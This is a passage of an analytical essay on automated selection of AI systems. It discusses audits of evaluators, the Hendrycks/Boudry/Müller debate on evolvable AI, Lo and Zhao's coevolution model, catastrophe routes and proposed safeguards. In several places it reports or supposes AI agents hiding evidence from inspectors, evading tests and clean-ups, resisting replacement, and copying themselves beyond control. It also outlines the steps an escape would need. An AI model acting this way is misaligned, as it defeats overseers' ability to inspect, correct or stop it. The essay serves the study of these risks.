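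AI can also help people check the criterion. OpenAI writes that faults in its benchmarks have recently become easier to find because AI models can examine every test and every failed attempt. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, people made the final judgements with a lot of help from AI agents. The human engineers still marked more problems as broken than the AI-assisted review did.

This argument assumes that people will spend the time they save on designing and checking evaluators. None of the studies above measured whether they do. The argument also assumes that people can find faults in an evaluator without spending much time on the outputs. People found most of the loopholes described earlier, including GenProg's empty list and the agent that deleted the markers of tool use, only by looking closely at a winning candidate. People can therefore inspect far fewer candidates than before, but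 they still have to inspect some carefully.

### When no evaluator can replace an expert

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task that has no good automated score. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

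Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small experiments and didn't start again when an approach failed. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work. One agent went through fifteen rounds of its own automated review without an acceptance. But the reviews listed serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An external AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. A selection loop that used this reviewer as its evaluator might have kept those drafts.

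This supports keeping experts in charge of accepting open-ended work, but the study is very small. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Since both papers were bad, the study also can't show whether the stricter automated reviewers could recognise a good one. The expert reviews took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, and nobody could review the thousands of candidates in a selection loop this way.

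### Keeping human preferences in the loop

People can also score the candidates themselves while a language model writes them. *REvolve* (2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes and evolves reward functions for reinforcement learning. Unlike Eureka, which relies on measurements from a simulation, REvolve turns people's preferences directly into fitness scores, and people also write comments on what GPT-4 should improve. It does not train a reward model to imitate people's judgments, so candidates can't get high scores by exploiting such a model's errors.

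Human judgment of candidates works best when each candidate is slow to produce. A reward function has to be used to train an agent before anyone can see how good it is, so people may have time to judge the results. If they had to judge packing rules, which a computer can test in seconds, they would soon tire, as users of interactive evolution did.

Human scoring also doesn't guarantee oversight, because people can choose a winner without understanding it. Someone may prefer the way one simulated robot moves without knowing that its reward function also encourages dangerous behavior in situations they haven't seen.

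### How much can random audits find?

If people can't inspect every output, they can inspect a random sample. If a fraction *p* of outputs is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Outputs with the fault | Chance of meeting it in 300 samples | Chance of meeting it in 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
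| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

The chance that a sample will catch a fault hardly depends on the total number of outputs. A sample of 300 works about as well for ten million outputs as for 100,000. So volume alone does not make oversight impossible, as long as the faults are reasonably common and people can recognise them.

Rare faults take much longer to find. At ten minutes each, 300 inspections take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. If each inspection needed two days of an expert's time, as a research paper might, even 300 would take 600 working days. The table's figures hold only if reviewers notice the fault whenever they see it. If they miss it half the time, the chance that 300 samples reveal a fault in 1% of outputs drops from 95% to 78%. Capable agents that expect inspection may also hide the evidence, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

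It makes sense to take part of the sample from the highest-scoring candidates, because selection concentrates flaws there. This doesn't help with harmful behaviour that has no effect on the score, or that appears only in rare situations after release.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing how well AI companies' staff understand their own research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the staff responsible at short notice. The staff would have to explain the design, the code and the process without AI assistance, but not why the model behaves as it does, since nobody fully understands that. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had corrected the problem.

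If staff didn't adequately understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The proposal deals directly with winners that nobody understands, and knowing that an audit might come could also make people check more. But no laboratory has tried it yet, and some staff might cram for the meeting. Audits could also miss a fault that both the staff and the auditors overlooked.

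### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias.

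These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Article 14 would require human oversight of only part of a selection loop. If a company evolved a program for ranking job applicants, people would have to be able to oversee the finished program, but the article does not require anyone to inspect the thousands of candidate programs that came before it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. They also warn that rules that apply only when a company releases a system do not address the risks of AI research inside laboratories, where companies use their newest models before the public can.

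## Could automated selection lead to a catastrophe?

When nobody checks a selection loop, it usually produces a bad program or a misleading advertisement, but some researchers expect much worse. They argue that competition will favour AI systems with traits that help them spread, whether or not those traits are good for people, and that people could eventually lose control of the process.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

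Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The first premise relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some systems spread faster because people buy, copy and imitate whatever works best. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Google's Chrome won so many users that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same technology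 as Chrome.

Hendrycks thinks that even if developers can decide what spreads, they will gradually lose this control because of competition. He tells an openly speculative story about how. Companies hand more and more work to AI agents, and people check the results carefully at first. After months or years without a serious mistake, the companies stop checking to save money. Companies that keep checking lose to those that stop. Eventually AI agents help develop the next agents, and a generation may last minutes instead of decades.

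The second premise is that selection would favor less scrupulous agents. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous agent has every option the other has and a few more, so it will sometimes get better results, and users who care only about results will copy it. The same reasoning applies to deceiving people and acquiring power. One careful developer can't prevent this, because other developers' agents would outcompete its well-behaved ones.

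"Selfish" here describes any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, with or without a motive. According to Hendrycks, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. The definition is so broad that showing an AI system is selfish is far from enough to show that it would resist its owners.

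The comparison of the two agents is also incomplete, because avoiding getting caught is an advantage only if the people who decide which agents to copy can't detect lawbreaking or don't mind it. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and proposes better-designed motivations, limits on what agents can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the evolutionary argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS on April 20, 2026. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with AlphaEvolve. In the ecosystem scenario, survival in an open environment determines which systems reproduce, and human control erodes.

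A small ecosystem of this kind has existed for decades. In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites and cheats still evolved, because programs that exploited others left more copies. Researchers keep such worlds inside sandboxes.

Müller and colleagues also worry about the breeder scenario. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps a cow or a beet escape from the farm. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions. The researchers therefore think breeders could lose control by getting the trait they wanted, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

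They also don't think that harm requires great intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do a lot of damage with the intelligence of an animal, especially in large numbers.

They also worry that imperfect containment favours whatever evades it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. If each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, two clean-ups leave about 100 ordinary copies and 250 that are good at hiding.

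| After clean-up | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share that hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| First | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| Second | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| Third | 1 | 125 | 99% |

The clean-ups have removed nearly everything. That is a success if the survivors can't multiply, but if they can, nearly all of the next million copies will be good at evading detection. Something like this happened in an experiment by Charles Ofria, whose self-copying programs evolved to detect his test and copy themselves more slowly while it lasted.

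AI systems might also evolve faster than bacteria, because they can pass on what they learn and don't have to wait for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of a language model that works out which abilities it needs in order to replicate, then finds code that provides them.

### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way and stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing.

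The two philosophers therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning that includes breeding to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and today's AI systems meet that standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself.

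Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. Breeders, however, bred useful plants and animals for centuries without knowing what a gene was, although some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

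In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies to the PNAS paper by Müller and colleagues. They had argued that because anyone can copy and change an openly released model, its evolution looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds without any central plan, and their different tastes led to different breeds. Müller and colleagues had also described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring.

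He thinks AI systems may well escape and reproduce on their own one day, but he expects an arms race rather than the end of humanity. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a global disaster, and obedient AI systems could help hunt down the escaped ones.

Two of Boudry's comparisons are weaker than they look. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich write in their joint paper that a chess program has no knowledge of what it is or how people trained it, and that is no longer a safe assumption about AI agents. His other comparison is with computer viruses. In the same paper, he and Friederich write that most viruses have no source of variation and so don't evolve by natural selection, which makes their history only modest evidence about programs that would evolve that way.

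The comparison with domestic animals doesn't rule out escape either. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, reports that domestication can make a species worse at living in the wild, but that many domesticated species have managed to live there anyway.

### What the two sides disagree about

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They say people will only be able to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, as a farmer judges a cow without reading its genes. Testing may then miss a disaster that happens only in rare circumstances, just as random audits miss rare faults. They think the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

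This is their strongest point, though it applies to some systems more than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers can read its changes, which are ordinary code, but nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way.

Everyone in this debate thinks that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate in the wild. He thinks the main disagreement is about how close such evolution is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. Evolution would require copies that persist, vary and compete over many generations, and neither side cites a case of AI agents doing this outside a sandbox.

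Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens while people still do the selecting. They expect human control to weaken as AI becomes more capable, whereas Boudry thinks a desire to dominate must come from something other than ability, either programmers or thousands of generations of blind selection. The later attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question, because investigators did not establish how OpenAI's agents came to behave as they did.

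Part of the dispute is only about what to call the cause. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry also accepts that companies could select for addictive products, as tobacco companies have done, but he blames the companies' motives rather than evolution. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it gives no reason to expect that selection by people will turn out well.

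Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule doesn't help anyone choose between measures, because it ignores what they cost and how likely they are to work. Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but this agreement gives readers who doubt his argument little reason to accept it.

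### An evaluator that nobody rechecks

Selection by an automated evaluator that nobody rechecks falls somewhere between breeding and selection in an ecosystem. People wrote the score, started the loop and can stop it, so they control reproduction in principle. But Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication comes in degrees. House cats, for example, live with people but mostly choose their own mates. In an unchecked loop, people could decide which candidates reproduce but leave that decision to the score, so candidates are selected without regard to anything the score leaves out.

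Such a loop is much more likely to produce an exploit of the fitness function than agents that want to survive. Tierra selected programs only for their ability to copy themselves, but the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for solving programming problems, and a drive for self-preservation doesn't help with that.

The risk is greater when the score measures something close to an agent's ability to spread. Suppose a company automatically runs more copies of whichever customer-service agent keeps the most customers, and nobody checks how the agent does it. An agent that makes cancelling difficult would multiply, and so would one that talks managers out of replacing it. The company chose the criterion, as a breeder does, but the criterion rewards an agent's ability to stay in use.

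Boudry and Friederich argue that evolved deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they see no compelling reason to expect that. Ofria's programs are a partial counterexample, since they evolved to evade two of his tests in turn. He noticed each time and eventually stopped them, but if nobody rechecks an automated evaluator, nobody will be there to catch the evasion.

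### A model of humans and AI evolving together

The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, whose work on faulty evaluators appears above, have also modelled what happens when AI systems compete to reproduce but still need people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft dated November 18, 2026), they ask when natural selection would favour AI that benefits people, even if nobody designs it to.

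The model divides AI systems into lineages, each consisting of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either does something useful for people or spends all its resources on replication. Lo and Zhao call useful behaviour "aligned", and it uses a fraction *c* of the copy's resources. With probability *p*, a shock such as a hardware failure hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore each aligned copy with probability *s* and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

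Under these assumptions, alignment is a kind of insurance. If people restore only aligned copies and the lineage can't restore itself, a lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage that helps some of the time grows a little more slowly but survives. If *s* is above 0.5 and people give no other rewards, the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth is

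*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

with negative results counting as zero and results above one as one. The table gives some examples for a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of alignment.

| Accuracy of targeting (*s*) | AI's capacity to restore itself (*h*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
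| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

So even perfect targeting makes AI helpful only a fifth of the time in this example, and the incentive disappears well before AI can restore itself as well as people can. Rewards in normal times work much better. If people give aligned copies enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment.

The incentive can also erode over time. If a lineage protects itself better by investing in its own repairs than by helping people, selection switches to favoring self-reliance and alignment drops to zero. Growth alone can have the same effect, because the same human effort must restore more copies. In the example, if *h* starts at 0.05, slightly more than a fourfold increase in the number of copies removes the incentive, even with perfect targeting.

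People may also stop targeting their help, because checking which systems deserve it takes effort and everyone else can enjoy the benefits without doing it. If the benefits are equally available to all, selection eliminates the people who check. If those who check get some extra benefit, checking can last, but only if enough people do it to begin with. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited behaviour that changes over human generations, which is hard to take literally given how quickly AI changes. Their account is more believable as a description of companies that would rather leave safety testing to somebody else.

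Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. Suppose self-directed activity harms people as much as aligned activity helps them, and AI's influence on human growth has no upper limit. Then at least half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive, far more than in any row of the table. If the share is lower and AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero. This can't happen in the model if AI can't restore itself at all, because a shrinking human population also leaves AI more vulnerable to shocks.

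Between these cases, the outcome depends partly on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AI that could partly restore itself. In 52% of them, alignment reached a safe level within ten human generations. In one pair of runs, people survived when there were five shocks in the first generation and declined when there was one. The more frequent failures slowed AI's growth and gave alignment time to rise.

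Lo and Zhao then add human control by letting people reduce the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed. Genuinely aligned systems prevail only when this penalty is moderate. Weak penalties don't change behaviour, and very strong ones can favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade control, because people's judgement is imperfect.

If copying later stops depending on human decisions, the alignment people have enforced gradually erodes unless human help still favours it. In the table's fourth case, a population that control had kept fully aligned would drift back towards 4% aligned.

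Lo and Zhao didn't fit the model to data, and its most alarming result depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that lineages compete for growth and that self-directed AI harms people, without describing how the harm happens. The model therefore can't show how likely extinction is, but it does give a reason to doubt that AI will treat people well merely because it needs them.

### Three routes to large harm

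Automated selection could contribute to a catastrophe through dangerous designs, agents that escape control, or a slow loss of human choice. Of these, only the escape of agents closely resembles the evolution that biologists worry about.

Dangerous designs are mainly a concern in biology. Some laboratories now run selection loops in which an AI model proposes proteins, robots make and test them, and the results guide the next proposals. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, describe a system that improved an enzyme over several rounds in ten days, work that could otherwise take many months. The same speed could help someone with harmful aims, and fewer people would see what was happening. Wang and colleagues rank such systems on five levels of risk and place fully automated loops at the highest, based on their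 judgement of the potential for misuse rather than a measured probability.

New proteins chosen by automated selection are unusually difficult to check, because nobody can reliably predict from a protein's design whether it is harmful, and making it to find out may itself be dangerous. Existing policy doesn't help much, because American rules on risky biological research rely on lists of known agents and types of experiment, which a new design may not match, and China's biosecurity law concentrates on physical containment. This route to catastrophe requires only a person with a bad goal or a score that leaves out safety, not a selfish AI.

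To escape control, a self-modifying agent would have to edit itself in ways that made it harder to supervise without lowering its score. It would then have to copy itself to computers its owners don't control, keep finding enough computing power to run, and survive attempts to remove it. Experiments have demonstrated some of these abilities separately, and agents have broken out of restricted environments. But the published self-modifying systems run inside sandboxes on benchmarks that people chose, and their progress levels off. An escape could also happen without any evolution, if developers trained a model capable of it. Selection would matter more after the escape, because each failed clean-up would leave behind the copies that were hardest to find.

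People could slowly lose their say in decisions even if no AI system escapes human control. Organisations could use scores to determine what people see, buy and read, as Meta did when it trained a model on clicks, and later do the same in hiring, lending or public services. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI systems could become part of society in ways that people can't reverse. Lo and Zhao cite work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on a similar gradual loss of human influence.

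This would be a catastrophe, rather than a series of bad decisions, only if people lost the ability to change the scores. That could happen if nobody remembered how to do the work without the system, or if any organisation that switched it off lost its customers to one that didn't. Airlines became safer partly because everybody notices a crash, but a slow decline in the quality of news or medical advice is harder to notice. But people have reversed bad metrics before, as OpenAI did within days when its update made GPT-4o too flattering. Of the three routes, this one has the most ordinary beginnings, but the step from there to an irreversible loss of control is the least well described.

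### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Müller and colleagues' main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which, according to the HUN-REN Centre, "needs to be absolute and complete". They want complete control because partial control favours systems that evade it. But complete control is already impossible for models that anyone can download, and a single authority with the power to approve every copy would itself be dangerous.

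Partial control is still worth having if it comes early enough. Preventing an agent from starting new copies leaves fewer variants to select from, whereas hunting for copies after they have spread favours the ones that hide. Similarly, antibiotics have saved many lives despite causing resistance. But controlling copying does little about the other two routes, because a dangerous protein design can do harm without any AI being copied, and people copy engagement-driven systems because they want them.

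Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving. They propose checking for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting itself.
- Something selects among the versions, such as a reward, a benchmark or sales.
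- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or similar means.

This list is useful because it applies to the whole system, not just the language model inside it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its sandbox limits its access to the outside world. If someone gave its agents a cloud account and permission to launch new copies, the system would have all five properties, even though the agents' benchmark scores might not change.

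Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, although their title calls for thresholds. Most commercial AI products are selected by sales and pass something on to later versions, so a checklist without quantities could either cover nearly everything or depend on the assessor's judgement. Rana and Singh's rules for release are clearer. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance. Shutdown tests are based on a system's behaviour, so they share the weakness that Müller and colleagues describe, and an agent might behave differently when it recognises a test.

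The list also leaves out whether anyone rechecks the evaluator. Two systems could have the same five properties, but people might inspect the winners of one every week while the other has run unattended for a year. A regulator should treat the unattended system as riskier.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each version's prompts, memories, tools, reward models and adapters (small additions that change a model's behaviour). When investigators find a harmful trait, these records can show where it began and which other versions inherited it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is one example. The records only help if the agents can't edit them and someone reads them, and people who misuse open models are unlikely to keep any.

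For biological design, Wang and colleagues want safeguards that grow stricter with the level of automation, but they leave the details to later work. They report that AI models that design proteins have no established safeguards, and that tests have exposed serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. A design can't hurt anyone until it is physically made, so checks on laboratories and suppliers can still stop one that the software should not have produced.

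None of these proposals does much to preserve human choice where organisations have adopted a metric willingly. Lo and Zhao recommend setting up effective evaluation, and rewards for systems that benefit people, while people still control which systems spread. Organisations would also need to be able to do without a system that fails the evaluation. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who scheduled operations, for example, may have to keep using a scheduling program even after it starts to favour the wrong patients.
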